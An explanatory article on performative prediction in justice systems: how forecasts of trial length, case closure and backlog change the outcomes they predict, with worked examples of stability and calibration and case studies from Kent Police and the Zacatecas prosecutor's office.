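# When Predictions Used by Courts and Agencies Change the Outcomes They Forecast

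## What does it mean for a forecast to change the outcome it predicts?

Courts, prosecutors and public agencies forecast how long a trial will last, which files will close soon and whether a hearing will take place on its scheduled date. They use those forecasts to assign staff time and hearing dates, which then affect how the cases go. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that using or publishing a prediction changes the outcomes it forecasts.

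In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a criminal court receives an assault charge with two witnesses and a dispute over phone messages. A statistical model fitted to the court's old records predicts the case will take fourteen months, which is long for an assault. The official who keeps the court's calendar has only a few early trial dates and gives them to cases that look quick, because more of those will fit. The assault case therefore gets a date thirteen months away. By then one witness has moved abroad and the other remembers less, the prosecution asks for more time, and the case ends in its fifteenth month. The forecast looks accurate. With an early date the case might have ended in seven months, but the court has no record of what would have happened.

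In court administration, a docket is the set of cases before a court or judge. A backlog is the set of cases that a court or office has received but not yet finished. Listing is the British term for deciding when and where a court will hear a case, and before which judge. The Judiciary of England and Wales warned in *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026) that every listing decision affects waiting victims and witnesses, defendants and the quality of the evidence.

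The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that altered the result, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that a public forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020.

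### What courts and agencies forecast

The obvious candidate is a forecast of how long a case will take. *Predicting delays in Indian lower courts using AutoML and Decision Forests* (2023) describes one model trained on 4.2 million Indian cases and another that identifies cases likely to exceed the average delay of about three years. In England, the Ministry of Justice has begun piloting a tool at two branches of the Crown Court, which tries serious crime. According to UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), a written ministerial statement, the tool should give listing officers fuller information about how long cases are likely to take. The estimate determines how many court days they reserve for a case, and so what else they can schedule.

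Other offices forecast whether a case will close within a set period. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the state prosecutor in Zacatecas, Mexico, that estimates which open files will finish within six months and gives staff a weekly list of 300. Police forces make a similar forecast when they estimate whether more work on a crime report will solve it, and they close the file if it probably won't.

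Courts also have to guess whether a hearing will go ahead. A trial is called ineffective if it cannot go ahead on its date and has to be rescheduled. Because some trials resolve early or become ineffective, courts schedule more than they can hear, a practice known as over-listing. The English judiciary's *Guidance for Resident Judges* (2026) permits this, and tells judges to weigh the likelihood of cases resolving or becoming ineffective against the harm to the people involved if the court does not reach one of them. A listing officer who suspects that a trial will not go ahead, and books another into its slot, has made a forecast and acted on it without using any software.

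Finally, ministries and agencies forecast total caseload. The Ministry of Justice's *Crown Court open caseload projections* (2025) mainly support policy development, capacity planning and resource allocation. In the United States, FedScoop reported that the immigration agency USCIS has a tool that forecasts application numbers and the resulting workload. These forecasts can influence how many judges or caseworkers are available to handle a person's case, even though they do not single out individual cases.

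### Three routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast most directly changes the outcome it predicts when the office using it moves time towards some cases and away from others. The size of the effect depends on how much that time affects results. In *Evaluating the effects of resources and solvability on burglary detection*, Coupe found that the features of a burglary determine whether police *can* solve it, but that they succeed only if they commit resources to it. A force that wrongly writes off a solvable burglary therefore tends to leave it unsolved, as predicted. Coupe studied police resources rather than a forecasting tool, so the finding supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how often forecasts trigger it.

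The people in the case may also change what they do. A defendant who expects a distant trial has less reason to plead guilty soon. A witness may lose patience, and lawyers tend to prepare for the date they expect. These effects are plausible. The Ministry of Justice warns that its caseload projections are sensitive to the rate and timing of guilty pleas. It has adjusted them for a trend towards later pleas, but does not attribute that trend to anyone's forecast.

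A forecast can change the outcome through the office's action or through the parties' reaction, and the two need different fixes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer will default and charges a higher interest rate, which itself makes default more likely. The bank could deal with this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. Customers may also rearrange their finances to get a better prediction, which is harder to fix. A court could replace its single estimate with a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen under each action it could take, such as the number of months expected with a spring date and with an autumn date. That would account for the court's own choice of date but would not, by itself, account for lawyers who learn which inputs change the model's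 forecast.

The remaining route is through the records that offices use to retrain their models, which means fitting them again to newer data. In the invented example, the database will show that an assault case with disputed phone evidence took fifteen months. Unless someone has also recorded that the court chose a late date because of a forecast, the next model will treat the delay as a property of the case.

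Government statisticians already guard against a similar problem. To estimate how much court time new cases will need, the Ministry of Justice uses the paths that cases took in 2018 and 2019, when the system was more stable. It uses these older patterns because courts have since been choosing which cases to advance as the caseload grows, so the cases they finish may not represent all the work coming in. But the older patterns miss later changes in behaviour, so the ministry has to account for those with separate adjustments.

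Together, the routes form a loop. An office fits a model to finished cases and uses its forecasts to assign time and dates. Staff and parties act on those assignments, and some cases finish sooner or later than they otherwise would have. The office records the results, fits the next model to them, and assigns time and dates again. Retraining closes the loop, but a forecast can alter a case the first time anyone uses it.

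### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if using it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if using it makes that outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, and they fill the road.

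Since 2018, Kent Police in south-east England have used a tool whose predictions could easily be self-fulfilling. McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues (2020) describe it in *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)*. After a first look at a minor assault or public order offence, staff answer eight questions, such as whether there is a named suspect or camera footage. A formula turns the answers into a probability that further investigation will solve the case. The software then recommends investigating, closing the case unless new evidence turns up, or sending it to a supervisor. Police seldom solve a case they have closed, so a low score will usually come true whatever the case's real prospects were.

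Kent tested whether this was happening. McFadzien and Sherman (2021), in *Hold them or fold them*, report an experiment in which 788 randomly selected cases went forward for full investigation, including 428 that the tool would have screened out. Police solved 19 of the 360 cases that the tool recommended and three of the other 428, or 0.7 per cent. Closing all 428 would therefore have made the forecast come true in about three cases that police would otherwise have solved. The other 425 stayed unsolved even with a full investigation. Because three is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2 per cent. The experiment is still close to a direct measurement of self-fulfilment, and its result is mostly evidence against it.

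This finding may not apply to criminal trials. Police solved only about 5 per cent of even the recommended cases, so a bad forecast could prevent few cases from being solved. Nearly every criminal trial ends eventually, so the forecast is about when it will end, and a late date directly adds to the wait.

A forecast is self-defeating when it prompts people to prevent what it predicts. For example, court staff may expect a trial to be ineffective because the prosecution has not handed over some documents. The judiciary's guidance asks each Resident Judge, the judge in charge of a Crown Court centre, to make sure that someone spots such cases and escalates them. If staff then chase the documents and the trial goes ahead, the forecast was wrong but useful, because it prompted them to act. An evaluator who counted only correct predictions would score it as a failure.

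The same forecast could instead have fulfilled itself. If the court had responded by booking a second trial into the same courtroom, and that trial had started first, the original trial would have lost its slot and become ineffective, as predicted. Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on what people do with it, so its wording and its accuracy on old data are not enough to tell which will happen.

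### Error, inherited bias and intended influence

The National Audit Office's *Reducing the backlog in the Crown Court* (2024) gave the Ministry of Justice's then latest prediction for March 2025 as 64,000 open cases. The actual figure was 76,957, a fifth higher. Such a miss does not show that the forecast was self-defeating, because forecasts often go wrong for ordinary reasons. When the ministry's next projection proved about 1,500 cases too low within months, the ministry attributed the gap to slightly fewer days of court sittings than it had assumed and more new cases than it had expected. To show that a forecast was self-defeating, one would have to show that the outcome would have been different if nobody had used it.

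Bias inherited from old data differs from feedback because it exists before anyone acts on the model. Sobrino and colleagues warn that their model may favour the types of case, places and procedures that have historically moved faster. Such a model can accurately forecast an unfair pattern. Feedback begins only when staff act on the forecasts and the neglected kinds of case fall further behind.

Past records often cannot show which part of a pattern is unfair. In the Kent data, a crime reported more than 28 days after the event had about a fifth of the odds of being solved, other things equal. Footage may have been lost and memories may have faded by then. Officers may also have tried less hard with late reports, in which case the formula carries that habit into new decisions.

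Some forecasts are meant to change the outcome they predict. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them, hoping to prove the predictions wrong. Caseload warnings work in a similar way. In its impact assessment for the Courts and Tribunals Bill, the UK government made the case for action by projecting that the Crown Court backlog, 79,619 cases in September 2025, could exceed 123,000 by the end of March 2030 "without action". By October 2026, Scottish Legal News reported, the government had dropped its plan for trials without juries but kept other measures, and almost 81,000 cases were waiting. If the 2030 backlog is well below 123,000, that alone will not show the projection was wrong, because the projection was for a future without action.

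A forecast can change its outcome intentionally or unintentionally, whether it makes that outcome more or less likely. The school warning and the traffic forecast are both self-defeating, but only the school warning is meant to be. The Zacatecas list, if it works, would be self-fulfilling more or less by design, since the prosecutor's office hopes that drawing attention to a file that can be closed will help to close it.

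### What it means for someone who is waiting

Suppose a court's model predicts that a victim's case will take eighteen months. If the case would take that long whatever court date it got, the forecast is unwelcome but helps the victim plan. If the case would take eight months with an early date, the victim has good reason to ask for one, and the forecast doesn't justify refusing. If the estimate reflects the court's past neglect of similar cases, the complaint is about that neglect. Checking forecasts against results will expose plain errors, but it can't distinguish a case that was bound to be slow from one that was slow because it got a late date.

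Many people are in this position. In early 2026, according to the Law Gazette, a record 22,124 Crown Court cases had been open for a year or more, and the median age of open cases was 196 days. Since 1 October 2026, judges in England and Wales have had to set priority by the likely impact of delay on the participants and on the fairness of the proceedings. A forecast of duration alone doesn't measure that impact because, as the Judiciary of England and Wales put it, six more months may matter little to one person and a great deal to another.

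There is little direct evidence on AI scheduling tools. The ministerial statement that announced the Crown Court pilots gave no results, and in June 2026 the Law Society, which represents solicitors, was still asking for a thorough evaluation with published outcomes, the Law Gazette reported. Sobrino and colleagues have planned a randomised trial in Zacatecas but reported no findings from it in January 2026. Police have used algorithms for longer, but Sayer et al. (2025), in *RUDI*, note that there are few independent evaluations of them and that forces often do not share their internal tests. The Kent experiment is a rare exception, but it concerned solving minor assaults rather than setting trial dates.

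## When does a forecast settle on a value that confirms itself?

Morgenstern argued against economic forecasting on the grounds that a forecaster can try to allow for people's reaction to a published forecast, but people will then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes escaping from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will go there to catch him, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the same reasoning starts again. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics could not, on their own, make economic forecasting possible.

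If a court announces a waiting time of 200 days and people's reactions make the actual wait 230, announcing 230 may change the wait again. The court needs a self-consistent forecast, one that equals the outcome that follows when people act on it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

### The reply of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction would still come true, using market prices as their example. Simon asked the same question about election polls, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

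A simple version of their answer uses a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from the lowest possible value to the highest. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows which outcome follows each forecast. If the curve has no breaks and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal, and each point where it does marks a self-consistent forecast. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

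The argument has two conditions. The outcome must have a floor and a ceiling, and it must respond to the forecast continuously, without jumps.

The proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists but gives no practical way of finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the announcement. If lawyers only half believe a court's forecast, the self-consistent forecast is different from what it would be if they fully believed it. In some settings, no such forecast exists. Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events* and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

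### Waits that respond to the forecast

Suppose that a court's waits, in days, follow the rule wait = 100 + 0.6 × forecast. Each extra day in the forecast adds 0.6 of a day to the wait, perhaps because lawyers prepare later and listing officers put off cases they expect to be slow. (The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.) A forecast of 100 days leads to a wait of 160. If the court then uses each wait as its next forecast, the following waits are 196 and 217.6 days, and they keep rising toward 250. A forecast of 250 days confirms itself, since 100 + 0.6 × 250 = 250.

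The first three forecasts are 150, 90 and 54 days short of 250, so each gap is 0.6 times the one before. The court needs ten rounds to get within a day of 250.

The self-consistent forecast of 250 days is accurate, but a less accurate forecast could lead to a shorter wait. If the court kept announcing 100 days, people would wait 160 days, which is 90 days less than under the accurate forecast, although the announcement would be wrong by 60 days every time.

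Other rules behave differently:

| Rule for the wait | Successive forecasts, in days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0.6 × forecast | 100, 160, 196, 217.6 | Rises steadily towards 250 |
| 300 − 0.5 × forecast | 100, 250, 175, 212.5, 193.8 | Swings around 200 and settles there |
| 100 + 1.2 × forecast | 100, 220, 364, 536.8 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 × forecast − 40 | 210, 212, 214.4, 217.3 | Drifts away from 200, although 200 is self-consistent |

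With the negative slope, a long forecast shortens the wait, perhaps because it prompts the court to bring in another judge. Every forecast except the last pushes the wait to the other side of 200, but the swings halve each time and die out. A series of self-defeating forecasts can therefore lead to one that comes true. Grunberg (1986) argued more generally in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating public predictions have, in principle, at least one correct alternative.

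With a slope of 1.2, every extra day in the forecast adds more than a day to the wait. In the third row no positive forecast is self-consistent, and the 1954 result does not apply because the rule has no ceiling. In a real court the slope would eventually fall, because parties would abandon cases or the government would pay for more sittings. The last row does have a self-consistent forecast, at 200 days, but updating moves the court away from it. A forecast that starts at 210 days rises every round, and one that starts at 190 falls.

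The sign of the slope depends partly on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. With a significant share of hermits, the model has a stable outcome that forecasters can predict if they understand the situation well enough. If nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations fulfil themselves, and the outcome depends on whether people believe the forecaster. In a court, a lawyer who skips preparation because the other side never seems ready is a tracker, and one who asks for an unpopular August date is a hermit.

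### From one number to a statistical model

Courts and agencies usually want a forecast for each case, which calls for a statistical model. In their 2020 paper, Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's settings, such as the weight it gives to the charge or the number of witnesses. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when an office uses a model with those settings. This distribution can differ from model to model, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes it stays the same whichever model the office picks.

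A loss function scores the error of each prediction, for example by squaring the difference between forecast and outcome. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) stand for the average loss of model θ on the cases that arise while the office is using model φ. Three definitions follow:

- The performative risk of θ is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data that its own use produces.
- A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). An office that retrains it on the data its use produces gets the same model back.
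- A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is scored on the data that its own use would produce.

Each round of retraining replaces the current model with the one that has the lowest loss on the data produced under the current model. A stable model is a fixed point of this process, as 250 days was for the waiting-time rule.

An office can check for stability fairly easily by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting a new model, and seeing whether the new one predicts those data any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data it produces contradicts it. Checking for optimality is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the office would need to know how each alternative model would perform on the data that its own use would have produced.

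Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between the two with a biased coin, and the same algebra applies to court files. Suppose an office has equal numbers of simple and complex files. If it forecast a 50 per cent chance of closing within six months for every file, 60 per cent of the simple files and 40 per cent of the complex ones would close in that time. For each percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50, the actual closing rate rises or falls by 0.3 of a point.

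The stable model then forecasts about 64 per cent for simple files and 36 per cent for complex ones, and the actual rates match. The optimal model forecasts 75 and 25 per cent, while the actual rates are 67.5 and 32.5. Its forecasts are wrong by 7.5 points, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because the exaggerated forecasts make the outcomes less uncertain. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. Complex files do worse under the optimal model than under the stable one, and a forecaster has a reason to exaggerate if the office judges forecasters on accuracy.

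### How weak the influence has to be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data change when people respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function in the model's parameters, and β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or data change.

The sensitivity, ε, measures how far the data shift when the model's settings change. The framework measures that shift with the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions were piles of earth, this distance would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting both how much earth is moved and how far. Sensitivity is low if similar models lead to similar outcomes.

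The strong convexity constant, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. A small change in the data moves the best fit only slightly if the loss rises steeply, but can move it a long way if the loss is nearly flat. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss and therefore, for a given γ, how far the best fit can move.

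Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the waiting-time examples with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of the slope. The condition is then that the slope lies between −1 and 1. With a slope of 0.6, each round leaves 60% of the gap, as found above.

If any one of the three conditions is missing, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never settles. In one such case, the loss is a straight line, and the model jumps between two extremes however weakly the data respond to it. When the model's influence is weak and the loss is well curved, stable and optimal models lie close together, at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how quickly the loss changes as the data change.

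The theorem doesn't show that any real institution meets its condition. The simulation in the 2020 paper used records of real credit applicants, but a formula supplied their reactions, so the simulation could not measure how strongly people respond in practice. A court would have to estimate how strongly outcomes respond to its own forecasts, which requires some deliberate or accidental variation in those forecasts.

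Just beyond the limit, finding a stable model becomes much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the task is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, meaning a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding one. The difficulty remains even when the loss is a simple quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. It concerns models with many settings, however, and a court that publishes one average wait can avoid it by searching along a single line of possible values.

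Training on older data as well as the latest can sometimes make forecasts settle even when they strongly influence outcomes. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining on data from earlier versions of a model as well as the latest one converges in a wider range of problems. Under the rule wait = 440 − 1.2 × forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 200, but a court that starts at 100 and refits to only the latest batch gets 320, then 56, then 373. If it fits each new forecast to the latest two batches together, the high results offset the low ones, and the forecasts oscillate towards 200. A court that trains on several years of records gets some of this damping without planning it. Pooling would not help if the slope were plus 1.2, because the errors would all be on the same side of the self-consistent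 forecast.

### When two different forecasts are both correct

Offices often use a cut-off to decide which predicted probabilities lead to action, and outcomes can jump at that cut-off. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where pupils' chances of graduating jump at the predicted score that triggers extra help. Such a jump violates the 1954 continuity condition and makes the sensitivity in the 2020 theorem unbounded.

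Suppose a prosecutor's office forecasts each file's chance of closing within six months and reviews those above 50 per cent. The files are alike, except that 70 per cent of reviewed files close in that time and 30 per cent of the others do. If the office forecasts 70 per cent for every file, it reviews them all and 70 per cent close. If it forecasts 30 per cent, it reviews none and 30 per cent close. Both forecasts are correct, and both have an average squared error of 0.21, so the office can't choose between them by checking their accuracy.

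Retraining locks in whichever one the first model happened to favour. Say that model gives files from one district a 55 per cent chance and files from another 45 per cent, perhaps because of random variation in the old records. The office reviews only the first group. The next model estimates rates of 70 and 30 per cent, and every later batch matches them. The gap has grown from ten points to forty, though the files do not really differ. The process settles after one round even though the 2020 condition fails, because that condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

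Of a thousand such files, about 700 or about 300 will close, depending on which forecast the office uses. The 400 extra closures require a thousand reviews, or two and a half per extra closure. The office has to decide whether the closures are worth that much staff time and whether its staff have something better to do with it. This is a policy choice, and an office that adopts whatever forecast its model first produces makes that choice without examining it.

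A different review rule can eliminate both self-confirming forecasts. Suppose the office instead reviews the files it gives a 50 per cent or lower chance of closing, because they seem to need more help. It then doesn't review files forecast at 70 per cent, and only 30 per cent of them close. It does review files forecast at 30 per cent, and 70 per cent of them close. Each retraining therefore switches the forecast from one value to the other, indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues used a similar example to show that a stable model need not exist.

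Farina and Perdomo solved this problem by choosing among several models at random. They proved that some mixture of models is always stable, however people respond. In the reversed example, the office could give half its files a forecast of exactly 50 per cent and the other half a forecast just above it. It would review the first half, about 50 per cent of all the files would close, and no single model would predict the resulting data noticeably better. To build such a mixture, an office can run any learning procedure whose average loss eventually gets close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and then draw at random from the versions it produced along the way. The drawback is that a court could give two identical cases different dates because it drew different models for them, and it would have to justify that to the people waiting.

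### Calibrated forecasts can still be bad ones

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the files given a 70 per cent chance of closing do close. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an office can always efficiently find forecasts that remain calibrated after people have acted on them. The papers of 1954 had shown only that such forecasts exist when outcomes change continuously with the forecast, whereas Perdomo's result allows outcomes to jump. It requires outcomes to stay within known limits, and it assumes that forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the information the model uses to make them. The second assumption fails if lawyers rewrite their filings to get a better prediction.

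The method works through cases one at a time, adjusting its forecasting rule after each result to correct past errors. This produces a long series of rules, and the office picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the number of cases halves it. The office can also require the forecasts to be right on average within chosen groups, such as types of offence or court districts.

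The same work contains an example of how poor a calibrated forecast can be. Suppose the chance that a file closes is one percentage point higher than the office's forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower if it is more. An office that mixes forecasts of 50 per cent and slightly above 50 per cent will be calibrated for practical purposes, and about half its files will close. Its forecasts explain none of the difference between files that close and files that don't, and their average squared error, about 0.25, is the worst that any forecast could have. If the office had forecast zero for every file, 1 per cent would have closed, and if it had forecast 100 per cent, 99 per cent would have closed. Either choice would have cut the error to 0.01.

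The two most accurate forecasts therefore lead to opposite results, with nearly every file closed or nearly every file left open. No real office's forecasts control outcomes so completely. In the Kent police experiment, the forecast could do little to change the result, so calibration there means roughly what it usually does. The more an office's action affects the outcome, the weaker a good calibration record is as evidence that the office chose well. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, likewise finds that a stable point can be a poor one, and that practitioners have less guidance than the number of available algorithms might suggest.

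### Retraining in a real court

The convergence results assume that an office can keep updating until its forecasts settle. Courts get few chances to update. In the first waiting-time example, the forecast came within a day of 250 after ten rounds. If the court let each batch of cases finish before making the next forecast, those ten rounds would take more than six years.

Complicated models can need many more rounds. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, count how many models an office must deploy to find a stable mixture if it assumes nothing about how people respond. In the worst case, the number grows with the number of settings multiplied by the logarithm of the precision required. For a model with eight settings and a tolerance of 0.01, that product is about 37, before constants and smaller factors. Their method needs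 exponentially fewer deployments than earlier ones. They have in mind large social media platforms, which might release a new model a few dozen times a year, but a court that retrained annually would take decades.

Delayed outcomes also distort the data. If a court refits its model after a year, the quick cases have finished and many slow ones have not. Unless the court allows for the unfinished cases, quick cases will be overrepresented in the data and the new model's forecasts will be too short. Retraining more often makes this worse. The court can instead refine its model privately as data accumulate and release a new version only occasionally. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that occasional releases converge faster than constant ones when forecasts strongly affect outcomes, though they require more data.

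In the basic framework, people also respond to each model as if it were the first one the office had used, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. But a court's backlog carries over from one year to the next, so a model that delayed many trials last year still affects the dates available under its successor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an extension by Brown and colleagues in which effects build up over time and retraining still converges, provided sensitivity is suitably limited. Farina and Perdomo's result on random mixtures also covers data that depend on every model used so far. Trust carries over as well. Góis and colleagues modelled people who stop believing a forecaster after inaccurate predictions and so react differently to the next one. Lawyers who have seen several trial dates fall through may well discount the court's next estimate.

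Finally, the theory assumes that the same model would produce the same outcomes whenever the court used it. A change in the law, in judges' priorities or in the number of sitting days breaks that assumption, as did the listing priorities that took effect in England and Wales in October 2026. Suppose a reform cuts 20 days from every wait in the first example, so the rule becomes wait = 80 + 0.6 × forecast. The self-consistent forecast falls by 50 days, from 250 to 200, because shorter waits lead to shorter forecasts, which shorten waits further. But a court that was forecasting 250 days would see waits of 230 days in the first round, then 218, then about 211. Anyone evaluating the reform after one round would find only 20 days of the eventual 50-day reduction.

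## How does a ranked list decide which cases are finished?

An office that reviews only the files above a cut-off can make its own forecasts come true, as the example of a thousand identical files showed. The state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas has such a cut-off. Its weekly list of intake-unit files likely to close within six months stops at 300.

The office cannot work on every file. It opens an average of 1,831 a month, formally closes 746 and resolves another 217 through settlements and similar alternatives to prosecution, according to Sobrino and colleagues, who developed the system with the office. In August 2024, about 55,000 files from earlier years were still open. GlobalMedia's *Zacatecas enfrenta rezago de 64 mil carpetas de investigación* reports a backlog of 64,202 files at the end of 2025, but that figure comes from a national census that may count files differently.

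### What counts as finishing a case

The intake unit takes complaints, carries out the early investigation and resolves what it can. The model predicts whether a file will leave this unit. A file counts as finished if prosecutors can do nothing more with it or if they transfer it to another unit to continue the work. These two outcomes mean very different things to the person who reported the crime, but the model's accuracy figures combine them.

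Shelving a file is common in Zacatecas. Of the 215,543 files the prosecutor's office held at the end of 2023, more than 86,000 were in a temporary archive and prosecutors had declined to investigate more than 57,000 others, which together make up about two thirds. Pórtico reported these figures from a state deputy, who put them to the head of the office. They cover the whole office, so the proportion in the intake unit may differ. Still, a list of files that are likely to finish could include many that staff are likely to shelve.

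### Why recent activity predicts closure

The model uses data from the office's case management system, which has recorded every investigation in the state since January 2014 and held over 234,000 files by August 2024. To imitate real use, Sobrino and colleagues picked a series of dates in 2023 and 2024, trained a version of the model on only the records available by each date, and checked its forecasts against what happened next.

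The best version was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Its precision in the top 300, meaning the share of the 300 highest-ranked files that closed within six months, averaged 0.735, or about 220 files. Choosing 300 files at random gave 0.258. Ranking files by how often the office had closed that type of crime in the past gave 0.253, which was no better than choosing at random.

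The strongest predictors measure the office's own recent activity. The top predictor is the number of times in the past year that the system logged a file as "initiated", which happens whenever one unit hands the file to another. The same counts over six months and two years come next. The time since the file was opened, the time since its last logged event and recent entries for progress also matter. Whether police had arrested a suspect at the outset matters less.

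A file may be active because it is nearly finished, for example because the two sides have agreed to settle and only the paperwork remains, or it may be nearly finished because somebody has been working on it. Working on a quiet file might achieve little in the first case, but in the second it might help just as much as working on an active one. The importance scores can't be used to decide between these explanations, because they measure how much the model relies on each variable.

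A file's score can also depend on which lawyer handles it, because the model's inputs include each lawyer's caseload, share of cases closed and rank among colleagues. Two people's reports of the same crime could therefore get different scores if they went to different lawyers. In early checks, a file's chance of appearing on the list and the list's precision varied between municipalities, especially the smaller ones. Sobrino and colleagues think differences in caseload and procedure probably explain this variation, but they want to keep monitoring it.

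### How attention could raise the next score

Two theft files with almost identical scores might rank 300th and 301st when the list stops at 300. A member of staff opens the listed file, rings the person who reported the theft and logs some progress. By the next ranking, the last event on that file is four days old, and the last event on the other is two months old. If new activity affects the scores as old activity did, the listed file moves up and the unlisted one moves down, although nothing about the thefts has changed.

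This loop can run without retraining the model because the scores change whenever staff log new events. In Zacatecas, a round of feedback could take a week, while a court that forecasts how long trials will take may wait a year or more. Retraining could strengthen the effect, because the newer records would contain more active files that closed and more quiet files that stayed open, and a model fitted to them might give activity even more weight.

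The loop would weaken if staff cleared the whole list quickly, because closed files leave the ranking and make room for those below. It is more of a problem when listed files attract activity without closing, because they can then keep their places for months. In the historical tests, about 80 of every 300 top-ranked files were still open after six months. Staff might also ignore the list, and then it would have no effect. Nobody has published measurements of any of these steps in Zacatecas.

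Sobrino and colleagues describe the list as a way to make cases visible. It doesn't assign files or require prosecutors to act above a certain score. Prosecutors can still work on unlisted files, which is a real safeguard when they know that one is urgent. But the list is only useful if making a case visible changes what staff do. If it does, the first step of the loop happens even though prosecutors keep full discretion.

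An experiment in Peru suggests that optional information can have this effect. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studied 1,405 cases that the national environmental enforcement agency wanted its 95 legal analysts to finish in the second half of 2023. An algorithm suggested completion dates before the end of the year, based on expected processing times and the analysts' capacity. Analysts saw these dates only for a random selection of cases and did not have to follow them.

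Showing analysts a date by which a case should be finished raised the share of cases finished by 31 December by about 4 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 40 per cent. The evidence is not strong, because the plausible range runs from about zero to nine points. The comparison also doesn't show whether analysts did more work or moved effort away from cases without dates. The effect in Zacatecas could be smaller, because a place on a list doesn't give people a target as a date does.

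The same experiment gives some support to leaving prosecutors in charge. Having the algorithm choose some analysts' cases as well as the dates reduced on-time completion by about 5 points. This is probably because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, a pattern that mostly disappeared when the algorithm assigned them. The suggested dates helped mainly where managers had assigned the cases.

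### The thousand files at the bottom

The Zacatecas system also produces a weekly list of about 1,000 files with the lowest chance of closing, which is used to find cases in which the time limit for prosecution may have passed. Under the state's criminal code, the limit for an offence that carries a prison term is the average of the minimum and maximum sentences, but never less than three years. Some sexual offences against children have no limit.

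These rules cannot be applied exactly because the database groups offences into broad categories and does not record all the legal steps that can restart or pause the time limit. Sobrino and colleagues therefore ran the analysis with the longest, average and shortest limits for each category. About 110 of the bottom 1,000 files appeared to have expired under the longest limit, 319 under the average and 652 under the shortest. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how many files in a random selection would have expired under the average limit, so it is unclear how much the ranking improves on chance.

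Staff would have to check each flagged file before closing it, and the system does not make a legal finding. A good reason for these checks is that a victim is better off knowing that a case has expired than waiting for news of a file that nobody has opened in years.

But together, the two lists could move a neglected file towards closure. A file that misses the top 300 gets less attention, has fewer events recorded and falls in the ranking. After some years it may pass its time limit and appear on the bottom list as a candidate for closure. The forecast that it was unlikely to progress would then look correct. This is only a possibility, and something similar was already happening without the system. When the researchers scored old records from July 2023 to March 2024, the number of apparently expired files in the bottom 1,000 rose steadily.

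The system flags a file only after it appears to have passed the time limit, when it may be too late to act. A list of files due to expire in the next six months would be more useful to victims, because staff could still act on those files. The list would succeed if staff prevented the expiries it forecast, making the forecast self-defeating.

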